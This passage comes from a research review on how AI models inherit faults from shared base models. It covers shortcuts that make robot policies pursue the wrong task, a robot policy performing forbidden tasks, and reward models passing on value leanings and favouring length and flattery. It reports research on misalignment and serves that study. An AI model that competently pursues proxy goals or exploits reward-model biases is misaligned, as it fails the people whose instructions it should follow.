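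These results do not settle the role of a common base. Two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights, so the regression does not isolate common descent. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97% of their joint errors. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Experiments on language models with a known common base can address the question more directly.

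Shared errors can have practical effects even when firms use different models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its system ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor match, since every firm was filling the same job.

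## Robot policies that follow a visual cue instead of the instruction

A robot policy acts over many steps, so unlike a classifier it can pursue a wrong goal even under the narrower usage of the term. If it learns to infer its task from the camera angle instead of the instruction, it may skillfully reach for the wrong object, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models adapted from pretrained vision-language models, so they also show what a base model contributes to such failures.

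### Teaching a vision-language model to move an arm

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Its image encoder turns an image into a series of vectors called visual tokens, which its language model processes together with the text tokens. Developers turn such a model into a robot policy by adding a way to output movements. In OpenVLA, the language model itself outputs the movements, coded as tokens. In π0 ("pi-zero") and SmolVLA, a second network called the action expert uses the vision-language model's internal representations to generate a short sequence of continuous movements.

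The policy then learns by imitation. Each demonstration consists of camera images, an instruction and the movements that carried it out. Training reduces the loss, which measures the difference between the policy's movements and the demonstrated ones. A policy can therefore reach a low loss whether it bases its movements on the instruction or on something in the images.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, turned nine vision-language models into policies with a minimal version of this recipe, which adds less than 1% new parameters and trains all the weights. Pretraining was important, since performance collapsed on two benchmarks when they trained policies from scratch. The image encoder also needed further training. In a simulated test with sequences of five tasks, freezing the encoder lowered the average number of tasks completed from 4.06 to 2.82 for a policy based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B,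 and from 3.51 to 0.50 for one based on PaliGemma. A good robot policy thus seems to need much of what its base model learned, but further training has to adapt it.

### How robot data link a task to a scene

Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, contains more than a million episodes that different groups recorded separately. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27 of its sub-datasets. The images within each one were far more alike than those in ordinary image collections, because a laboratory cannot easily change its room or camera positions between episodes. The sub-datasets also had little in common, with only 165 of 182,158 tasks appearing in more than one.

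The scene alone can therefore reveal which sub-dataset a demonstration came from, and so which tasks are likely. Xing and colleagues show that three policies trained on this collection consistently picked up a coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The coke task came from a different sub-dataset than the spoon task.

They also analyse the problem mathematically. Let $u$ stand for what should determine the action, such as the instruction and the position of the object, and $v$ for what should not, such as the viewpoint. Take two sub-datasets of equal size that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and assume that task and viewpoint are independent within each. Then

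$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between $u$ and $v$, $H$ is entropy (a measure of variety, in bits), and $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within both sub-datasets. A value of 1 means that task and viewpoint determine each other. If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, the four entropies are 2 bits each, $C$ is 8, and the result is 1/3.

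Variety thus weakens the association only relative to everything else that varies. The mutual information is one bit in both examples, because the viewpoint still reveals the sub-dataset. A policy with eight possible tasks could use the viewpoint to rule out four of them.

A second formula is meant to give an upper bound for sub-datasets that overlap, but it does not hold in general. It gives zero whenever the sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints. Suppose both contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints, but one has 90% of the first task and 90% of the first viewpoint, and the other has 10% of each. The true value is then about 0.32, so sharing examples helps less when the proportions remain skewed.

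The experiments provide better support for mixing the data. In simulation, Xing and colleagues paired one set of tasks with one range of viewpoints and another set with another range, then swapped the ranges in testing. When they widened the ranges or moved them closer together, three kinds of policy went from relying completely on the viewpoint to succeeding some of the time. One of the three, Diffusion Policy, had no language input and no pretrained vision-language model, so this kind of shortcut does not require such a model. But when they added variety by giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint, success in the swapped test fell to zero for a policy called MiniVLA, presumably because every viewpoint now identified a single task.

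In an experiment on a real arm, π0 was fine-tuned to put either of two objects on a plate, with each object's demonstrations recorded by a different camera. When the cameras were swapped, it succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded with both cameras, raised this to 75% and eliminated the viewpoint shortcut. The added demonstrations never showed either original task from the swapped camera, so π0 seems to have learned more generally to ignore the viewpoint. The percentages are rough because each condition had only ten trials.

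### A crossed test with two camera angles

Xing and colleagues trace the shortcut to the data but leave open whether some models resist it better than others. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained on the same demonstrations of two tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The tasks require an arm to fetch a bowl from one of two places, and each had its own camera viewpoint in training. The crossed test paired the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other.

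They measured two rates. The success rate is the share of crossed trials in which the policy completed the instructed task. The shortcut rate is the share in which it attempted the task that belonged to the viewpoint, which they judged by whether the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl location. The results below come from the condition with the largest difference between viewpoints, averaged over three training runs with 80 crossed trials each. (The last two policies are variants of SmolVLA, discussed further on.)

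| Policy | Success, familiar pairings | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |

π0 and SmolVLA have similar success rates but fail in different ways. π0 almost always went for the bowl associated with the viewpoint. Its demonstrations were correct, but they were equally consistent with following the instruction and with doing the task associated with the viewpoint, so its behaviour fits goal misgeneralization. SmolVLA did neither task in 90% of the crossed trials, which fits capability misgeneralization.

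The evidence from π0 is weaker because the shortcut rate counts only first grasps, which may not have led to completed tasks. Xing and colleagues, who designed the set-up, had removed the second bowl from the scene, so a policy that followed the viewpoint would have reached for an empty spot. If the bowl was also missing when π0 was tested, the grasps show where π0 was heading but not that it could complete the task.

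### Policies that finish the wrong task

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted completed tasks. They kept the familiar LIBERO scenes but gave instructions for other feasible tasks, such as fetching an object that had only been part of the background in training.

| Policy | Completed the new instruction | Completed the scene's training task instead |
|---|---|---|
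| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The policies competently pursue a proxy, which here is the whole scene instead of the viewpoint. Shah and colleagues require that a policy be capable of the intended task, and there is some evidence on whether these policies were. In one set of tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the training task called for. π0.5's success rate at the new instruction rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so the familiar object had been keeping it from doing tasks it was capable of. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%, which suggests that it often lacked the ability as well.

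Ordinary benchmarks can hide this problem. With the instruction removed, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of the standard LIBERO tasks and π0.5 completed 51.7%. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained on pictures alone that succeeded in 44.6% of household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that also had instructions. But on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, OpenVLA-OFT completed only 10.0% without instructions, about what it would get by choosing one of the ten tasks at random.

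Policies can also take shortcuts based on words in the instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials (79%) and stalled in the other 25. Its success rate on plain instructions was 78%, so the word "not" made no detectable difference. They describe such behaviour as goal misgeneralization in a robot, which seems fair, although OpenVLA was responding to the task named in the instruction rather than to a visual cue. None of its ten training instructions for these tasks had contained a negation.

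*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the policy GR00T-N1.6 followed instructions about position every time but instructions about colour only 5% of the time, because it had learned to move down whenever an instruction contained the word "red". Making a policy attend to language therefore doesn't guarantee that it will follow the meaning of an instruction.

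### The same demonstrations with another backbone

To see what the base model contributes, Gerigk and colleagues kept the demonstrations and SmolVLA's design the same but changed its vision-language backbone. They replaced the usual SmolVLM2 with the earlier SmolVLM1 (a variant called SmolVLA-V1), PaliGemma (also π0's backbone), or Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The policies with other backbones generally did worse, and the PaliGemma policy was the most prone to shortcuts. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general benchmarks, but the policy built on it had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate. Size did not help either, since SmolVLA is much smaller than π0.

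Zhang and colleagues compared nine backbones. A backbone's scores at answering questions about pictures correlated with robot performance on one benchmark but showed no apparent relation to it on two others. On one of those two, the smallest backbone, Kosmos-2, performed best. The study measured how often the robots succeeded, not whether they relied on shortcuts, so it supports only the broader point that general benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a backbone will work in a robot.

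Action pretraining also influences these comparisons. SmolVLA's action expert has already trained on robot demonstrations before it is fine-tuned on a new task. SmolVLA-VLM has the same SmolVLM2 backbone, but its action expert starts from random weights. SmolVLA-VLM is therefore probably the fairer baseline for judging the other backbones, and the effect of the backbone is harder to see when they are compared with it. Its shortcut rate in the LIBERO test averaged 17% with a standard deviation of 28 points, which would be consistent with one of the three runs following the viewpoint about half the time and the others hardly ever. The paper's text nevertheless describes this variant as free of shortcuts. SmolVLA-V1 averaged 45% with a standard deviation of 26 points, and with only three runs each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

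In a second simulator, RoboTwin, a robot had to put a block on the left or the right, and in training the background colour indicated the correct side. SmolVLA's shortcut rate was 0%, while SmolVLA-VLM and SmolVLA-V1 both reached 100%. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-VLM share a backbone, so the difference between them must come from action pretraining. But π0 also had action pretraining and still followed the background every time, so such pretraining doesn't reliably prevent the shortcut.

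The evidence that the backbone matters therefore rests mainly on the PaliGemma and Qwen variants in one simulated task. It would be stronger if the same ranking of backbones had appeared with other cues and more training runs.

### Where the cue enters the computation

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside the policies. Their measure, action margin, uses the final-layer activations from which a policy generates its movements. They first average these activations over the training demonstrations of each task, which gives one reference point per task. In a crossed case $x$, the instruction belongs to one reference point, $c_{task}$, and the viewpoint to the other, $c_{cue}$. If $h(x)$ is the policy's activation in that case, the action margin is

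$$m(x) = \frac{\lVert h(x) - c_{task} \rVert - \lVert h(x) - c_{cue} \rVert}{\lVert c_{task} - c_{cue} \rVert}$$

Suppose the activation is 8 units from the instructed task's reference point and 4 from the cue's, and the two points are 10 apart. The margin is (8 − 4) / 10 = 0.4, and a positive value means the activation is closer to the cue. With distances of 3 and 9, the margin would be −0.6, meaning the activation is closer to the instructed task. The margin always lies between −1 and 1.

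They calculated an average margin for seven policies at three sizes of viewpoint difference and compared these 21 values with the shortcut rates. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.83. Assuming no ties, this means that more than nine in ten pairs of cases were in the same order in both rankings. The p-value of about 1 in 7 million exaggerates the certainty, because the 21 cases come from only seven policies and so are not independent.

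Calculating the margin takes no robot trials, which could make it useful as an internal check. But it requires crossed pairs of pictures and instructions, so someone must already suspect the cue. It also measures a policy after fine-tuning, so a developer choosing a base model would first have to train a policy on each candidate.

The researchers used attention knockout to find which inputs move the margin in π0, SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA. One layer at a time, they stopped the action tokens from attending to a single source, such as the picture or the instruction, and recalculated the margin. If blocking attention to the picture at one layer lowers the margin from 0.4 to 0.1, the picture was contributing 0.3 towards the cue at that layer.

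In all three policies, the image pushed the activations in the early layers towards the viewpoint cue. The policies differed in how well later layers corrected for this. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled the activations back towards the right task, but in the two policies more prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went the wrong way. Similarly, the newer pathology models encoded the hospital more clearly than the older ones but relied on it somewhat less in diagnosis.

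### Making the visual cue unreliable

Their remedy, task scrubbing, makes the cue harder to use during training. A small classifier tries to guess the task from the visual tokens, averaged into one vector. Training improves the classifier, but it changes the visual part of the policy in the opposite direction, so that the classifier's guesses get worse. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{action} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{task}$$

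where $\mathcal{L}_{task}$ is the classifier's error and $w$ sets its weight. A step called gradient reversal flips the sign of the classifier's signal before it reaches the visual part. SmolVLA normally keeps its vision-language model frozen, so there the researchers added a small trainable adapter for the signal to act on.

The table shows the rates in crossed trials before and after scrubbing.

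| Policy | LIBERO success | LIBERO shortcuts | RoboTwin success | RoboTwin shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4% → 64% | 17% → 0% | 0% → 45% | 100% → 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 0% → 83% | 100% → 0% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | not tested | not tested |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% |

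Scrubbing failed in some runs, which the averages don't show. In LIBERO, it worked for two of the three π0.5 runs, but the third still followed the viewpoint in most trials. In RoboTwin, one SmolVLA-VLM run did much worse than the other two. Scrubbing also sometimes hurt performance on the familiar pairings, most clearly in RoboTwin, where π0.5 fell from 97% to 57% and SmolVLA-VLM from 95% to 50%.

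Scrubbing left the cue in the representation, and simple classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual tokens. The researchers think scrubbing worked because the visual signal kept changing during training, which made the instruction the more reliable guide. Directly penalizing attention to the image was less effective, leaving shortcut rates in LIBERO of 68% for π0 and 79% for π0.5.

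SmolVLA had never taken the shortcut, yet scrubbing raised its crossed success from 10% to 73%, and the attention penalty raised it to 67%. These gains make its original failure harder to classify. Both methods reduce the influence of the picture, so the viewpoint was probably disrupting SmolVLA's movements even though it did not send the arm to the wrong bowl. The failure still counts as one of capability because SmolVLA did not carry out a recognisable wrong task, but the same proxy may have contributed to it.

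Gerigk and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. When only the cup's colour coincided with the side in training, SmolVLA never took the shortcut in crossed trials, and SmolVLA-V1 took it in 17.5% of them. When a blue towel in the background also coincided with the side, the rates rose to 27.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for SmolVLA-V1. Scrubbing reduced both rates to zero and raised success from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for SmolVLA-V1. Each figure comes from a single training run, with 40 crossed trials.

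Scrubbing will probably be less effective in ordinary use. The researchers chose the weight $w$ separately for each policy, partly by looking at success in crossed trials, and a developer who doesn't know the cue cannot run those trials. Every experiment also involved only two tasks. A policy with hundreds of tasks may need the scene to work out what an instruction refers to, and scrubbing might suppress that useful information along with the cue.

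### An inherited susceptibility

Researchers sometimes describe visual shortcuts in robots as inherited. *RoboView-Bias* (2025), a benchmark of visual bias, says that robot systems can inherit and amplify the biases of their vision-language models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, suggest that backbones may pass on visual details irrelevant to action, which a policy can then turn into shortcuts. They repeated the crossed viewpoint test with a policy of their own. It never completed the instructed task, and its score for following the viewpoint was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training it to predict future states in a representation designed to leave out the viewpoint raised success to 58% and lowered the score to 0.05. This confirms the shortcut and offers another remedy,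 but they did not vary the backbone to test whether the shortcut comes from there.

In these crossed tests, the proxy cannot have come from the backbone. A vision-language model may well represent the camera angle, but its pretraining would not have linked a particular angle to fetching a particular bowl. The researchers created that link when they chose the demonstrations.

A policy may inherit from its backbone a greater or lesser tendency to rely on whatever cue its demonstrations contain. This inherited susceptibility differs from an inherited proxy, such as the yellow circle in the ImageNet experiments, which the base model already associated with a response before anyone adapted the model. If two companies train different robots on a susceptible backbone, one robot might come to rely on the camera angle and the other on the colour of the table, so both would be unreliable without sharing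 a wrong goal.

There is only modest evidence that even the shared susceptibility to shortcuts comes from the PaliGemma backbone. π0 and the SmolVLA variant with PaliGemma share that backbone but differ in other ways, and both take shortcuts readily, which fits this explanation. But MiniVLA also took the shortcut in every crossed trial, and with fewer than a billion parameters it is too small to contain PaliGemma.

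Robots can also inherit a proxy in the strict sense. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that printed stickers can mislead a simulated household robot about which object it is looking at, a weakness that comes from its CLIP-type image encoder. Robot policies that serve as base models might also pass on proxies. The three policies that picked up the coke can were trained on a large, general collection of demonstrations, from which they learned to associate scenes with tasks. If a developer fine-tuned one of them for a new job, those associations might persist if the new demonstrations never contradicted them. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning several policies from one such base on different tasks and checking whether they all revert to the same original task in the same original scene.

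## Reward models that keep the value leanings of their base model

A reward model is a language model trained to score other models' answers. Developers use its scores as the reward when they train a chat assistant, so a fault it inherits from its base model becomes part of the training objective. The imagined camera drone, whose reward came from a wolf detector that relied on snow, had this kind of problem. In real reward models, the best-documented inherited traits are value leanings. Reward models built on Meta's Llama models give relatively high scores to words such as "freedom", and those built on Google's Gemma models do the same for words such as "love".

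### From preference pairs to a score

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt $x$, and a judge has marked one of them, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability that the judge prefers $y^+$:

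$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Widening the difference to 3 points raises the probability to 0.95 and lowers the loss to 0.05.

Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the loss, and even a large set of pairs covers few of the comparisons a reward model may later have to make. If no pair provides evidence about whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love", training will probably not change much of what the base model's representation implies about them. For a similar reason, fine-tuning on pictures without yellow squares did not remove the squares' influence.

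### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a simple way to look for inherited value leanings. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, about 256,000 tokens for a model built on Gemma and 128,000 for one built on Llama 3. Of two reward models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one scored "LOVE" highest and the Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest.

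They did this for ten leading reward models and compared the rankings. On its own, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how similar two rankings were. It added little once the regression included each model's place on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models (its coefficient was 0.05, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard place). But the two factors are hard to separate, because three of the four Gemma-based models were in the leaderboard's top five and all six Llama-based models ranked lower.

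### Agency words and communion words

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for a pattern in these differences. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). The ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored the dictionary's words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

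When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is important because a reward model that simply gave high scores to communion words would rank them highly for both prompts.

The differences had a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The leaning is also relative, since even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens (3.67 versus 2.33 on average). Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

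A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When prompts asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When prompts asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the prompt asks.

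The 54 prompts contain only two questions, each worded 27 ways by combining three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time" and three ways of asking for one word. The reward models differ in size as well as base. Three of the Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. To attribute the difference in value leanings to the base, Christian and colleagues needed to find it in the base models and then reproduce it under controlled conditions.

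### The same split before reward training

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary language models without the reward training described above, also differed in the probabilities they gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The differences again reversed on negative prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions showed this split, so it existed before instruction tuning.

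They also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. The idea comes from the way developers use reward models. They train a policy, here the assistant, to earn a high reward without moving far from the base model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{base})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{base})$ over the policy's answers, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. As Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) write it in *PoEM*, the policy that maximises this objective is

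$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{base}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is its base probability times the exponentiated reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, use the formula to replace $r/\beta + \log \pi_{base}$ in the objective with $\log \pi_r + \log Z$. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

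The policy has no effect on the first term, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi_r$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{base}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the log ratio alone determines how the reward ranks them. The formula works for almost any two language models, even if neither came from the other. Putting Gemma in the place of $\pi_{base}$ and Llama in the place of $\pi_r$ gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. (Christian and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty but still multiply the log ratio by it, where they should divide. The order of the tokens is the same either way.)

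The following probabilities are invented, and $\beta$ is 1:

| Token | Gemma | Llama | Log ratio | Weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | almost 0 |

The implicit reward puts "Freedom" 3.18 points above "Love". For "Freedom", multiplying Gemma's probability of 0.05 by $e^{2.08}$ gives Llama's 0.40, and for "Love", multiplying 0.60 by $e^{-1.10}$ gives 0.20. The piece of code gets the highest reward, although neither model would give it as an answer. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, as in the last column.

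To check this weighted score, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Those words then had the ten highest scores. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B without this fine-tuning, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

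The implicit reward is the difference in probabilities in another form, so it is not independent evidence that reward models inherit anything. With the weighting, the score is also no longer the exact reward that would turn one model into the other. The split is less clean further down the list, where Llama's favoured tokens include "Friend" and "Har", presumably the beginning of "Harmony".

### Training on identical preferences

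The strongest evidence for inheritance comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained both with the same settings on the same preference pairs, about 77,000 from the Skywork collection. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and scored its whole vocabulary.

The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and then stabilised with more than half of the training still to come. The two models moved towards each other on the words whose ranks changed most. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

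They then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the pairs mattered little, but more pairs left a smaller gap between Llama and Gemma, and roughly 100,000 seemed necessary to mitigate it. Each run went through its data twice, so the runs with more pairs were also longer. The plateau in the Skywork run suggests that longer training on the same pairs would not have been enough.

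The figure of 100,000 does not hold for every base model. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during the Skywork run and remained after training on the largest set of pairs. The researchers describe this part of the work as exploratory.

A large gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained from Gemma and Llama on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Christian and colleagues caution that the training method may be responsible. These "generalizable reward models" keep the base model's output layer and are trained partly to preserve its ability to generate text, which could also preserve its leanings. The two models that chose "LOVE" and "freedom" in the 2025 study were trained this way too, so that example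 may overstate how much ordinary reward models keep their base model's leanings.

The training method used in the controlled runs may have preserved more of the base model than other methods would. The runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. In the ImageNet experiments, biases were generally weaker after full fine-tuning than when the base was frozen. Christian and colleagues did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so removing a leaning could take a quite different amount of data when all the weights can change.

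### Reward models from the same pretraining run

Gemma and Llama differ in their data, design and developers, so comparing them cannot show which part of pretraining matters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared much more similar base models. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each base, again with different seeds. Within each size, all 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

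The reward models' errors still depended on their pretrained base. The researchers used one reward model to choose the best of several answers from a language model, then scored that answer with the other reward models. Those built on the same base as the first model gave the answer a higher score than those built on a different base. When two reward models from different bases each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

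All the reward models were trained on the same preference data, and sharing pretrained weights made their errors more alike. The pathology studies lacked this comparison. It is good evidence that several systems can inherit faults from one base model, although the experiment does not identify the features responsible.

Other faults appeared whichever base model the researchers used. With three of the five reward models, training an assistant for helpfulness led it to include lists in about half of its answers, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Averaging the five reward models' scores did not prevent this. A fault shared by separately trained base models probably comes from shared data, as with the hospital signature in pathology. Here, that could be the preference pairs or the text used in all five pretraining runs.

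### A leaning without a right answer

The head jerk that guided Hans coincided with the right answer. Nobody has shown that agency or communion words similarly coincide with better answers. "What is the greatest thing ever?" has no correct answer, and Christian and colleagues did not report that judges tended to prefer answers containing either kind of word. The Skywork run gives some evidence against such a link. If communion words had marked the better answers, training should have pushed both models towards them, but the Gemma-based model moved away from some of them.

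The leaning is probably better described as a starting point that the preference data did not fully override. It is inherited and still influences the scores, but it is not clearly a Clever Hans feature.

Answer length fits the description of a Clever Hans feature better than value leanings do. In one of the summarization datasets that Eisenstein and colleagues used, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and a policy trained on the resulting rewards wrote summaries about twice as long as before. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, finds that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist even in five high-quality reward models. But the preference data contains the link between length and quality, so a reward model can learn it there without inheriting it from its base model.

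The 2025 token study contains another probable proxy of this kind. Some reward models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", even as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that judges reject. If so, the association between these words and rejection comes from the preference data, not from the base model.

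A preference for common words is a better candidate for an inherited proxy. Most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to more frequent English words, and some did so even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. Pretraining teaches a model to give common words a high probability because this helps it predict text. Scoring answers doesn't require this tendency, and the researchers suggest it may carry over from the base model. They did not trace it there, and judges may also prefer answers in plain language.

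### From the reward model to the policy

A reward model gives scores but does not act on them, so it cannot competently pursue a wrong goal by itself. The formula for the optimal policy shows how an inherited leaning could affect a policy that does act. Suppose a leaning adds 0.5 to the score of one answer relative to another. The odds of the first answer against the second are then multiplied by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is about 1.6 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A weak penalty (small $\beta$) can therefore turn a slight leaning into a strong one, although real training stops short of the optimal policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to errors that come from the judges' state when they compare answers, and notes that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in actual systems.

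There is direct evidence that other traits, including the preference for lists and long summaries described above, pass from reward models to policies. *RM-Bench* (2024) compared policies trained with the same data and settings but different reward models. Reward models that put substance ahead of style tended to produce policies with less bias towards style.

Researchers have not shown that value leanings in particular pass from a reward model to the policies trained with it. Christian and colleagues write that the leanings show up in the behaviour of downstream language models, but they trained no policies, and their evidence is the list of tokens that the reward models score highest. No published study seems to have trained policies with Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models and then measured agency and communion in the policies' answers.

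One reason for doubt is that reward models normally score whole answers, and a preference between single words may have little effect on the score of several paragraphs of advice. In the 2025 study, a search for high-scoring multi-token answers gave patterns similar to those for single tokens, but these answers were still very short and responded to the same sort of question. Policies may also differ less than the reward models that train them. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 policies from one base model on 20 simple rewards, such as varied vocabulary or formality. By their measure, the changes in the policies' probabilities varied in about half as many independent ways as the rewards did.

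The necessary experiment looks feasible. Hamidieh and colleagues have already trained policies from a single base on ten public reward models from different groups, although they did not measure values. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains the same policy with the original and an edited version of a reward model's last layer, keeps everything else the same, and uses a separate model to check the answers for needless length, unsupported confidence and flattery. The same procedure could instead compare reward models built on different bases and count signs of agency and communion in the answers.

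Such an experiment would also have to vary the policy's own base. A policy built on Llama starts with Llama's leaning, and the penalty for moving away from the base helps to preserve it. If the reward model is built on Llama too, the leaning enters the formula twice, through $\pi_{base}$ and through $r$. Developers have a practical reason to match the two, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that policies often failed to improve when the reward model had a different starting point, even if it scored well on the benchmark. A leaning in a finished assistant would therefore not show by itself whether it came from the reward model or the assistant's own base.

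## Dispositions that language models take from pretraining or a shared base

The value leanings found in reward models are preferences between single words. Other researchers have studied whether language models take broader dispositions from pretraining, meaning tendencies to respond in a certain way across many situations. Examples are a readiness to talk like a villain or to put frankness before kindness. Unlike a proxy, a disposition need not coincide with the right answer in training. A model can also have a disposition without working towards a particular outcome, which a goal would require.

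### Bad car advice and bank robbery

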